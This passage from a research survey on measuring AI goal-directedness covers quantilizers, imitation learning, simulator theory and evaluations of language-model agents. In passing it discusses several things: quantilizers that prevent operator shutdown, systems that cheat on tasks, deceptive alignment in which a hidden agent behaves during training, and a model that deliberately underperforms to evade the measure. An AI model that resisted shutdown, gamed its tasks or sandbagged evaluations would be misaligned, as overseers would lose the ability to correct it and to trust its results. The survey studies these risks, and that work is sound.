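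*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule for a quantilizer. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. Starting with the best action and working down, the quantilizer gives each action a probability of D(a)/q until the total would exceed 1. The action at the cutoff gets whatever is left, and the actions below it get nothing. With eight equally likely actions and q = 0.3, the best two get 0.125/0.3 = 0.417 each, and the third gets the remaining 0.167. When q is 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it always takes the best action with nonzero base probability.

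Now suppose that each action has a cost c(a) that the utility function leaves out. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. So if no cost is negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the base

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base. Some cases reach the limit. If the base is equally likely to choose any of eight actions, and the best one has a hidden cost of 8 while the others have none, the expected cost is 1 under the base and 8 for a maximizer. For a quantilizer with q = 1/2 it is 2, the most the bound allows.

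Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same limit on costs achieves a higher expected utility. If no action may have a probability above D(a)/q, a policy maximizes expected utility by raising the highest-utility actions to that limit first, as a quantilizer does.

The proof doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful. But the guarantee is useful only if the base's own expected harm is tolerable and the system can sample from the base accurately. The guarantee also assumes that actions have no hidden benefits. Suppose half the actions have a hidden value of 10 and the other half −10, averaging zero under the base. If the harmful half has the higher utility, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 takes only harmful actions and loses 10 each time. Carey proves a weaker bound for cases where the hidden benefits have a known limit. If neither benefits nor losses have a limit, only copying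 the base offers any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the goal was to make a robot hop forward, but the reward was for leaning forward, so a system trained to maximize the reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. Only the hopping quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than a system that imitated all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theorem's guarantee applied. The guarantee allows this result, because it only limits how much worse than the base a quantilizer can be. The trained quantilizers were also only approximations, because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

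### Scoring eight actions

Suppose eight actions have utilities from 1 to 8, and the base distribution makes them equally likely. A satisficer accepts any utility of at least 5 and chooses at random among the four actions that qualify. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 also chooses at random among the top four. The two have the same policy, so no measure based on their actions or outcomes can tell them apart with these options. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the options. If every utility fell by 4, no action would meet the satisficer's threshold, but the quantilizer would still choose from the top half.

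These are the scores in bits. The threshold utility is 1 for the top four actions and 0 for the rest.

| Policy | Expected OP | MEG, full utility scale | MEG, threshold utility | MEG, any utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among all eight | 1.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice among the top four | 1.85 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the fourth-best | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 3 |
| Always the best | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

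The random satisficer's expected OP is 1.85 bits, the average of 3, 2, 1.42 and 1. A satisficer that always takes the fourth-best action scores 1 bit. This is less than the expected OP of a system that chooses among all eight actions at random, even though the satisficer has higher expected utility (5 versus 4.5). As with the three prizes, averaging bits gives a higher score to a gamble that sometimes reaches the best outcome.

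If the observer ranks outcomes as the satisficer does, all satisfactory outcomes tie, and each scores 1 bit. Both satisficers then have an expected OP of 1 bit, which equals their MEG for the threshold utility. Much of the 1.85 bits therefore comes from distinctions between satisfactory outcomes, which the satisficer ignores.

**MEG on the full scale** measures the least reduction in randomness needed to reach a policy's expected utility. The random satisficer's expected utility is 6.5. The soft-optimal policy with the same expected utility takes the best action 38 percent of the time, the fourth-best 9 percent, and one of the bottom four 14 percent. It predicts the satisficer only moderately well, because the satisficer takes each of the top four actions equally often and never takes the others. The satisficer that always takes the fourth-best action scores almost zero, because its expected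 utility is only slightly higher than that of random choice.

**MEG for the threshold utility** uses a model that gives each of the top four actions a probability of 1/4, for a score of log₂(8 × 1/4) = 1 bit. This model describes the random satisficer completely, and no other utility function predicts it better. All three policies that always succeed score 1 bit, including the maximizer's, because the threshold utility is the same for 5 and 8.

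When any utility function is allowed, the score measures only how predictable the choice is, so the fixed satisficer gets 3 bits for seeming to value only the fourth-best action. But it may have no particular preference for that action. If it examines the options from worst to best and takes the first with a utility of at least 5, it will always stop at the fourth-best. It would have taken the best action if it had examined that one first. In that case, the extra 2 bits come from the order of the search, as with Simon's chess player. An experimenter could check this by shuffling the options.

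### The best one percent

With a very large set of actions, we can describe each action by the fraction r of the base distribution that is at least as good. Its OP is then −log₂ r. A quantilizer draws r evenly from the interval between 0 and q, so we can write r as q × v, where v is a random number between 0 and 1. This gives

expected OP = log₂(1/q) + average of −log₂ v = log₂(1/q) + 1/ln 2

With q = 0.01, the two terms are 6.64 and 1.44 bits, about 8.1 in total. A single sample from the base distribution, with no optimization, has q = 1 and already scores 1.44 bits, so selecting the top one percent contributes only 6.64.

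If the base distribution is uniform, the quantilizer's MEG for the corresponding threshold utility is also 6.64 bits, because random choice has an MEG of zero. With a full scale of evenly spaced utilities instead of a threshold, its MEG is slightly lower, at 6.20 bits.

The 6.64 bits also determine the bound on expected hidden cost. Selecting a fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits and can multiply that cost by at most 1/q, so each further bit doubles the bound.

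### A human-like base

The two measures differ when the base distribution describes a person's behavior, because MEG still compares the system with uniformly random action. Suppose that, of the eight actions, a person takes those worth 5, 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A quantilizer with this base and q = 1/2 takes the actions worth 6, 7 and 8 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

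| System | MEG, full scale | MEG, threshold utility | Divergence from its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the person | 0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with the person as its base | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizer with a uniform base | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

The copy doesn't select anything, yet its MEG score for the threshold utility is the same as either quantilizer's, because the score includes the effect of the person's good sense. An observer can isolate what the quantilizer adds by calculating its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base, which is 1 bit in both cases. When the action set is large and OP uses the base as its default, this divergence equals the expected OP minus the part that would be there without optimization.

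The difference can be much larger in realistic settings, where most possible actions are useless. Suppose a person would consider only 1,000 of a million possible plans, each equally likely. A copy of the person has a MEG of about 10 bits for a utility function that rewards only those 1,000 plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses among the best ten, and its highest MEG is 16.6 bits, of which selection accounts for only 6.64.

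### Sampling from a language model

A language model can serve as a base distribution because it can generate samples. In the comments on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, one reader suggested that drawing N samples and taking the best is almost as good as quantilizing and easier to implement. This method is known as best-of-N sampling.

Best-of-N sampling has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the samples, which happens with probability at most N × D(a). The rest of Taylor's proof applies unchanged. But best-of-100 sampling optimizes less than a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In 37 percent of cases, none of the 100 samples falls in the top one percent. The expected OP of best-of-100 sampling is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/ln 2, or 7.5 bits, compared with 8.1 for the quantilizer.

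The same reader noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, also keeps a model close to the base model by penalizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The reader thought the important part of Taylor's work was the proof that quantilizers are optimal when all we know about the true cost is that its expected value under the base distribution is bounded.

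A divergence penalty doesn't provide this guarantee, because it limits an average over actions, not the increase in each action's probability. Suppose a model takes one action a quarter of the time and otherwise behaves like its base, which takes that action one time in a million. The divergence is 4.2 bits, less than the 6.64 bits of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But the action has become 250,000 times as likely. If it is the harmful one, the expected harm can rise by the same factor.

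Best-of-N sampling generates and scores all N answers each time, and it doesn't change the model. Training a model to quantilize is harder. A writer in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called it an open problem when comparing quantilizers with risk-averse AI systems, which value each additional gain less than the one before. Unlike quantilizers, risk-averse systems can still be expected utility maximizers, so they could get the maximum MEG for their own utility function while having little incentive to pursue extreme results.

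### Low scores and safety

A low score for the stated goal doesn't limit the harm a system can do. The fixed satisficer's full-scale MEG is only 0.03 bits, but if the fourth-best action is the only harmful one, the satisficer's expected harm is eight times that of the base, and a maximizer can't do worse. The quantilizer has a higher MEG, 0.60 bits, but can at most double the expected harm. It is safer because it spreads its choices over several actions. Full-scale MEG doesn't reflect this spread because it depends only on how much utility the choices earn.

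A satisficer might also build a maximizer, since this can be a very effective way to get a satisfactory result. Suppose the best of the eight actions is to build one. The satisficer that chooses at random among the top four will build it a quarter of the time, but its scores will be the same as if that action were harmless. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing over control is very unlikely under its base distribution. If the base is a person's behavior, and the person would build a maximizer one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 100. But if it makes this choice every day, the chance that it builds one within 100 days can reach 63 percent.

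MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. That matters if the harm comes from the whole sequence, such as ten small purchases that together make a weapon. If the harm from each decision doesn't depend on the others, the harms add up, and the total stays within ten times that of the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption, and gives an efficient algorithm to find the policy.

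Rare actions in the base can be harmful even in a single decision. Suppose one person in 200 cheats at a task, and cheating earns a higher score than any honest attempt. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then cheats half the time, because cheats make up half of the top one percent. The guarantee still holds, since cheating has become exactly 100 times as common, but it offers little protection here. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer would cheat only 5 percent of the time, though its honest work would also score lower on average. The best q therefore depends on how common cheating is, which the designer may not know.

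A uniform base can be worse than a human one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers with a uniform base, among other decision rules. A rule is retargetable, roughly, if changing its utility function can redirect it toward other outcomes. If most outcomes require a system to keep running, most utility functions will favor keeping it running. Suppose one of eight actions lets an operator shut the system down and the other seven prevent it. With a uniform base and q = 1/2, the system prevents shutdown at least three times in four, however the utility function ranks the actions. With a base that allows shutdown 99 times in 100, the same q keeps the chance of preventing it to at most 2 percent.

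## Imitators and simulators of goal-directed agents

A quantilizer with q = 1 copies its base distribution without any selection. Language models start out similarly, because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote. Those people had goals, and a system that copies them might acquire those goals too. *When can a mimic surprise you?* notes that some AI safety researchers nevertheless consider such systems safer than ones trained on rewards, often because they seem less driven by goals.

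In an unchanged environment, a perfect copy has the same MEG and OP as the original, as the engineer's lookup table did. Cases are harder when an imitator copies several systems or faces a situation that none of them faced.

### Two kinds of mice

Suppose half the mice in a laboratory always go to the cheese and the other half always avoid it. Each mouse has an unsigned MEG of 0.69 nats for cheese. An engineer trains an imitator on equal numbers of unlabeled recordings of both groups, and it learns to go each way half the time. The random baseline does the same, so the imitator's MEG is zero for cheese and for every other goal.

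The engineer then adds a prompt that tells the imitator which kind of mouse to copy, with each kind named equally often. The imitator now copies the right mouse every time, but it still gets the cheese in only half the runs, so its score toward cheese alone stays at zero. If the observer adds the prompt to the target variables, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, the utility function can reward getting the cheese after one prompt and not getting it after the other, and the score returns to 0.69.

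| System | MEG toward cheese | MEG toward cheese and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that seeks cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mouse that avoids cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Imitator without a prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Imitator with a prompt | 0 | 0.69 |

An observer who scored only the runs in which the prompt names a cheese-seeker would also get 0.69, but for a different goal. The imitator seems to pursue cheese in those runs, but across all the runs it seems to pursue whatever the prompt names. Neither score shows that the imitator represents a goal, because a toy car with a switch that sets whether it rolls toward the cheese or away from it would get the same scores.

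OP gives similar results. With random turning as the default, a cheese-seeker scores 1 bit and a cheese-avoider scores 0, while the imitator averages half a bit with or without the prompt. The imitator's score rises to 1 bit only if the ranking of outcomes depends on the prompt.

The loss of goal-directedness in the unlabeled mixture illustrates a general rule. For any given utility function, a perfect imitator of several systems can't have a higher MEG than the average of theirs. The imitator's expected utility is the average of theirs, and MEG rises more and more steeply as expected utility moves away from the random level, so calculating MEG from the average utility gives a lower score than averaging the systems' MEGs. If nine mice in ten seek cheese and one avoids it, every mouse scores 0.69, but the imitator scores 0.37.

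### When the surroundings change

The recordings an imitator learns from don't fully determine what it will do in new situations. If the cheese is nearly always on the right, mice that learn where it usually is will go right, and an imitator can match them by learning either "go right" or "go where a hungry mouse would go". If someone moves the cheese to the left and the imitator can tell, only the second rule will lead it there. An imitator therefore adapts like a mouse only to the extent that it has learned to predict how the mouse would adapt.

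Unlike the reinforcement learning processes that *Discovering Agents* counts as agents, ordinary imitation training doesn't respond to the effects of the system's actions. It compares predictions with recordings without carrying out the predictions. If an engineer changed the effects that the imitator's outputs would have after training, the trained policy would be the same unless the change also affected the mice while she was recording them.

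This separation no longer holds once a model's outputs enter later training data. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs, so a later model that explains the formula the same way predicts the new text better. Training can thus favor computations that reduce prediction error by changing the world. The post stresses that this can happen without the model wanting anything.

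### The simulator and its characters

A language model's prompt has the same role as the label on the mice, but is far less precise. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how a model that only predicts text can hold a conversation. A developer writes an opening that describes an assistant and includes sample dialogue. The software adds the user's words, and the model continues the text as such an assistant probably would.

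Shanahan and colleagues adopt the pseudonymous writer janus's distinction between a simulator and its characters. The simulator is the model together with the procedure that samples text from it. A character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the researchers argue that the simulator has none of its own, not even simulated ones. A user who coaxes a polite assistant into making threats has brought out another character that the training text supports, and has not uncovered the model's hidden agenda.

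Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, and then gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it had not chosen one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think a model's character is likewise a range of possibilities that the conversation gradually narrows. They add that a model could commit to an object by writing it down in a monologue hidden from the user.

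An unlabeled imitator of mice comes to act like one kind of mouse in the same way, if it can see its own earlier moves. Suppose seekers go toward the cheese with probability 0.8 and avoiders with probability 0.2. On its first turn, the imitator goes toward the cheese with probability 0.5. If it does, that move is evidence that it is copying a seeker, and the probability for the next turn rises to 0.68. After two such moves the probability is 0.76, and after three it is 0.79, close to a seeker's 0.8.

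If the mice never err, the imitator's first turn determines which kind of mouse it imitates for the rest of the run, so over ten turns it gets either all ten pieces of cheese or none. Its MEG for the number of pieces is zero, because it gets five on average, as a random mouse would. Its MEG for a utility function that rewards getting all or none is 6.24 nats, out of a possible 6.93. Measured over whole runs, the imitator therefore appears to be directed at consistency, which is not a goal of either kind of mouse. Measured over only the last nine turns of a single run, it also scores 6.24 nats, for either seeking cheese or avoiding it, depending on the run.

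The twenty-questions test shows that a model hasn't committed in advance to one object, but it can't rule out a goal that all the model's characters serve. A more direct test would be to use MEG to check whether one utility function that ignores the prompt predicts the model's behavior under a wide range of prompts. If it did, that would count against Shanahan and colleagues' view. They also accept that their distinction "starts to look a little moot" when a character can send emails or persuade users. An email has the same effects whether the model has a goal or is only playing a character who has one.

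### After reinforcement learning

Shanahan and colleagues were describing base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers usually go on to train these models with rewards, which critics of the simulator account think can give them goals of their own. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes instead that ChatGPT still only simulates, and that punishing it for playing bad characters has left it always playing the same helpful one. The essay replaces its writer's earlier view that ChatGPT had stopped simulating and now pursued helpfulness as an agent would.

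The two-mouse imitator shows how much these descriptions have in common. Suppose an engineer gives it a reward of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and charges it λ for each nat by which its policy diverges from the original imitator. The best policy under this scheme is

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

Since the old probabilities are equal, this is the soft-optimal policy from the definition of MEG, with β = 1/λ. At λ = 1.44, the imitator gets the cheese 80 percent of the time and scores 0.19 nats. At λ = 0.5, it gets the cheese 98 percent of the time and scores 0.60 nats. The lower the penalty, the more goal-directed reward training makes a system that had no measurable goal before.

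One turn per run isn't enough to tell whether the 80 percent imitator usually plays a seeker or has become a seeker that sometimes errs, but ten turns would be. In the first case, the imitator would get all ten pieces in most runs and none in the rest. In the second, it would miss about two pieces in a typical run. If the original imitator produced only all-or-none runs, the formula leads to the first case, because a run with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward. Training with this penalty can therefore change how often each character appears, but it can't create a new one.

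This supports the account in *Janus' Simulators* when the penalty is strong and the rewarded behavior is already common, but less so when the penalty is weak. A real language model gives almost all text a nonzero probability, so a large enough reward can make a behavior common even if no one in the training data would have shown it. The model's behavior then depends mostly on the reward and very little on the people it first learned to imitate.

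Some people reply that reward training only adds layers to a machine that is still basically predicting the next token. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a later essay on the same blog, argues that this confuses levels of description, because an AI system is a next-token predictor only at the level where a person is a predictor of the next sensation. If the comparison is right, the fact that a system learned by prediction doesn't show that it lacks goals, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a particular model has them.

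### Does predicting an agent require becoming one?

Another argument for goals concerns the prediction task itself. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that models trained to do it would probably not think as humans do. His first example is a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict what follows.

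In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader called the comparison between predicting text and being human a type error, because brains also predict their inputs and perfect prediction would be as hard for a brain as for a model. Yudkowsky answered that he was rejecting only the claim that training on human text must limit a model to human ability. Another reader doubted that real models could ever predict so well, and added that writing text that takes over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the sources the model predicts would have written it.

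Cohen and Hutter make this last point their main argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitator. They then restate six opposing arguments in their own words and answer them. Four concern ways an imitator might acquire a goal.

The first objection, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator that sees competent people at work might learn to pursue their goals far more ruthlessly than they did. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data, and that it would be complicated to suppose that people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few. They add that even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from a plan that seizes control of the world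 to make sure it succeeds.

In Yudkowsky's version, an imitator of people must be able to plan, because people do, and its planner might discover that taking control is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and returns a plan. An imitator that works out how someone would get computers built by sending emails has not sent any. This answer applies when the plan is only computed inside the model. Software that carries out whatever the model predicts does execute a plan, but it is the predicted person's plan, with that person's goal and roughly that person's skill.

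Yudkowsky earlier supposed that a good predictor has to choose what to pay attention to, and that the part making these choices has accurate prediction as its goal and would predict better with more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only visible effects of its choices have been within the computation. The simplest model of those effects leaves out the rest of the world, so this part has no reason to think it could gain resources there.

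The last of the four is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network might contain an agent that imitates people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal afterward. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also argue that such a network must already contain a part that predicts people correctly, and that the hidden agent's only job in training is to approve that part's output. That job requires no intelligence, so training should put the agent's share of the network to better use. They admit this is "not a knockdown argument".

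Their replies are strongest against the idea that imitation by itself creates a new and more ambitious goal. They offer much less reassurance about goals that people already have, since an accurate imitator of a fraudster commits fraud. The replies also depend on the system still imitating people, so they don't apply to one that developers have since trained with rewards.

### Asking for more than the demonstrators did

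Imitators can outperform the systems they copy. Suppose an imitator learns from mice that go to the cheese 80 percent of the time, then always makes the move it predicts is most likely instead of sampling. It gets the cheese every time, and its MEG rises from 0.19 to 0.69. Choosing the most likely move removes the mice's random mistakes, but if most of the mice turn the wrong way at the same corner, the imitator will too.

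An imitator can also combine what different demonstrators know. If some mice run from the nest to a well, and others run from the well to the cheese, an imitator that has learned which move the mice make from each square can go from the nest to the cheese, even though no mouse made the whole trip. Janus, quoted by a reader in the same discussion, held that the regularities in the data as a whole, not the best single performance, limit what a model can learn.

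Users can ask for rare results by describing them in the prompt. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes this as selecting worlds that satisfy some objective, weighted by how likely they are given the present world. It suggests, among other things, having a model simulate a superhuman AI safety researcher. Bits help to show how far such a request goes beyond the data. As with a quantilizer, asking for a result with default probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of selection. A million recordings should contain nearly a thousand examples of a 10-bit result and about one of a 20-bit result. They would almost certainly contain none of a 30-bit result, so the imitator would have to generalize to produce one.

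But a rare result isn't necessarily difficult to produce. A particular sequence of 30 left and right turns is also a 30-bit result, and an imitator that has learned single turns can easily produce it. Imitation becomes difficult when the request calls for something the imitator can't assemble from familiar pieces, which may be true of a superhuman researcher's work.

Rare requests cause a further problem because the most likely source of the described text may not be the one the user had in mind. Suppose only one in 10,000 documents claiming to prove a famous conjecture is correct. Given a prompt that introduces such a proof, even a perfect predictor will write a wrong one 9,999 times in 10,000, so better prediction doesn't help. The user needs another 13.3 bits of selection, which might come from a program that checks proofs and discards the wrong ones. Similarly, if a model predicts that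 AI systems will write most research by 2050, it may respond to a request for a paper from that year by imitating an AI system, with whatever goals it predicts that system will have.

An imitator may also become less reliable as its output gets longer. A reader of Yudkowsky's post summarized an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that each token a model samples takes it slightly further from the human text it learned from. In the reader's example, ChatGPT wrote during a chess game that a queen was gone when it wasn't, continued as if this were true, and began making nonsensical moves. If a model had a 1 percent chance at each step of making an error it could never correct, it would complete 100 steps without one 37 percent of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never. Others replied that people constantly make and fix such errors, and that outside information can correct a model. For example,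 a chess program that rejects illegal moves can keep errors from accumulating.

People can also go far beyond what anyone has taught them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* describes a thought experiment in which mathematicians are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, though they received no new data. AlphaZero also improved the longer it trained, without any human games to copy. An imitator that had learned only the mathematicians' existing results would have no new results at the end of the month. To match them, it would have to imitate how they make discoveries, keep what it found, and build on it.

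## Language-model agents: separating goal pursuit from task success

A language model that builds a poor tower out of blocks may be unable to build a better one, or may be able to but not use that ability. Known-utility MEG can't tell these cases apart, and a MEG score for the model's own text isn't very informative because the text is its behavior. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a model's abilities separately or look for its goals in its internal workings.

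### Comparing a model with what it could do

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues score how fully a model uses its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (capable result − random result)

The random result is the average from choosing actions at random, and the capable result is the best average that the model's abilities allow.

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimeters tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the tallest pair averages 17.5. Suppose a model could reach 17.3 centimeters by measuring as carefully as it can, but reaches only 16.5. It scores (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15) = 0.65. A model that measures badly and could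 reach at most 16.5 scores 1 for the same tower.

To estimate the result the model is capable of, the experimenters ask it for the height of a single block and record its errors. They then run a simulation 10,000 times, each time adding errors of this kind to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that appear tallest.

In the other three tasks, the goal is two towers as equal in height as possible. In the easiest, the model is given the heights and only has to name an arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, while the environment randomly changes a fifth of its actions and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task keeps these conditions and also requires the model to measure the heights. Separate subtasks test how many arrangements the model can generate, how accurately it calculates the resulting tower heights, whether it picks the best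 arrangement, and whether it can build a given one.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies. On the two tasks that involve measuring, no model clearly reached a score of 1, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring heights was only one step in a larger task. With five blocks, neighboring heights differ by 0.83 centimeters on average, and a single measurement of an 8-centimeter block is typically off by about 0.8 centimeters. Measuring each block once therefore often puts two blocks in the wrong order. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements,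 and continued without taking them.

Goal-directedness scores differ from task performance. No model was perfect at planning and building two towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they had been given, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

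The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling, and how many measurements they took when measuring was the whole task, although some Gemini models were exceptions. This is modest evidence for a stable trait, because there were only eight models, and three of the four tasks share most of their subtasks, so their scores aren't independent. The paper says that establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

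Long conversations can also make a model perform worse. To check for this, the experimenters led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation that was at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way, so length wasn't the main explanation for their worse performance on the full task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Neither message contained any information about blocks, which supports the view that the model had ability it wasn't using. Even with encouragement, though, it fell well short of the result it was capable of.

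The measure would not detect a model that is equally careless on every task. If the model measured each block only once, both when measuring was its only task and when it was part of a longer one, its capable result would be as low as its actual result, and it would score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks. This assumption fits the models they tested but would fail for a model that deliberately underperformed on the subtasks.

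The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short will score low on building towers if it stops measuring early, even though it may be pursuing brevity very well.

### A map inside the model

An agent that walks into a dead end may be pursuing its goal sensibly but be mistaken about where the walls are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal and colleagues tried to find out what an agent believed about its surroundings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a complete text map of a grid and asked it for one move at a time toward a goal square. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes without loops.

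The agent always chose a best move in open rooms, but only 66.6 percent of the time in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A habit such as "always go right" would have failed on the changed grids, as the mouse's habit did when someone moved the cheese.

The model was less reliable when a grid contained something that looked like a goal. It succeeded every time when it needed a key to open a door on its route. But when the experimenters removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in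 games.

They then looked for the model's own map in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing. The probe was right about 70 percent of the time. It did best on 11-by-11 grids, where it was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for a simpler linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry and often missed walls, but even on the largest grids they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

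The experimenters could now judge each move against both the real grid and the decoded map. The last column of this table gives the share of moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map. All figures are percentages.

| Grid width | Right on real grid | Right on decoded map | Mistakes the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
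| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, the decoded map explains 58 percent of the mistakes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But on any inaccurate map, some wrong moves would be right by chance, and they don't report how many. At every size, the real grid also accounts for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map does. If the model were using the decoded map, we would expect that map to account for its moves better. They suggest that the model works with a range of possible positions, which the probe reduces to one. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates makes it easier for any move to count as right.

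Behavior and internals also diverged after the model had reasoned about its move. The decoded map's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, while the next move became easier to decode. A second kind of probe, which predicted ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent after. It was best at predicting all of the first five moves before reasoning, when it got them right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1 percent of the time, but that is a weak baseline because real routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

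A model doesn't necessarily use the information that probes can read from it. To test this, the experimenters ran the model on two versions of a grid that required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once, either at the map or just before the answer, changed it. So the information that determines the move is in the model, but nobody has shown that the model uses the particular signals the probes read.

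### Classifying models by their activations

Arghal and colleagues knew which goal to look for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without naming a goal. They start from different ways of generating policies. An experimenter could pick a random reward function and take a policy that is nearly optimal for it, or do the same with a sparse reward function, which is close to zero almost everywhere. Policies for sparse rewards usually have to look further ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is then

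G = P(policy | sparse rewards) / P(policy | ordinary rewards)

If both sources are equally likely at the start, a classifier can estimate this ratio. When it gives an 80 percent probability that the policy came from sparse rewards, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In an analogous experiment on language models, copies of LLaMA-2-7B were trained further on math problems. Some copies were corrected on every token (dense) and others on only one random token per text (sparse). A classifier then learned to tell the two kinds apart by their activations. Its best accuracy was above 70 percent on copies trained with a different set of math problems, and it placed copies corrected on ten tokens between the dense and sparse ones. It also labeled a model trained on people's preferences between answers as sparse about 66 percent of the time, which fits the theory because that method gives one signal per text.

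The analogy is weak, though. Making rewards sparse changes which policy is best, but the error on one randomly chosen token is, on average, the same as the error over all the tokens. Both kinds of copy therefore learn to make the same predictions, though one gets noisier feedback. The classifier may be detecting that noise, and Xu and Rivera warn that it may have learned some feature of the training process unrelated to goals.

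One of their checks on simpler systems failed in a similar way. They took policies trained to drive a simulated taxi and altered 70 to 80 of the policies' moves, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the goal-directedness ratings, but the ratings hardly changed. The classifiers seemed to measure how often a policy left the taxi where it was.

### Whose goal is it?

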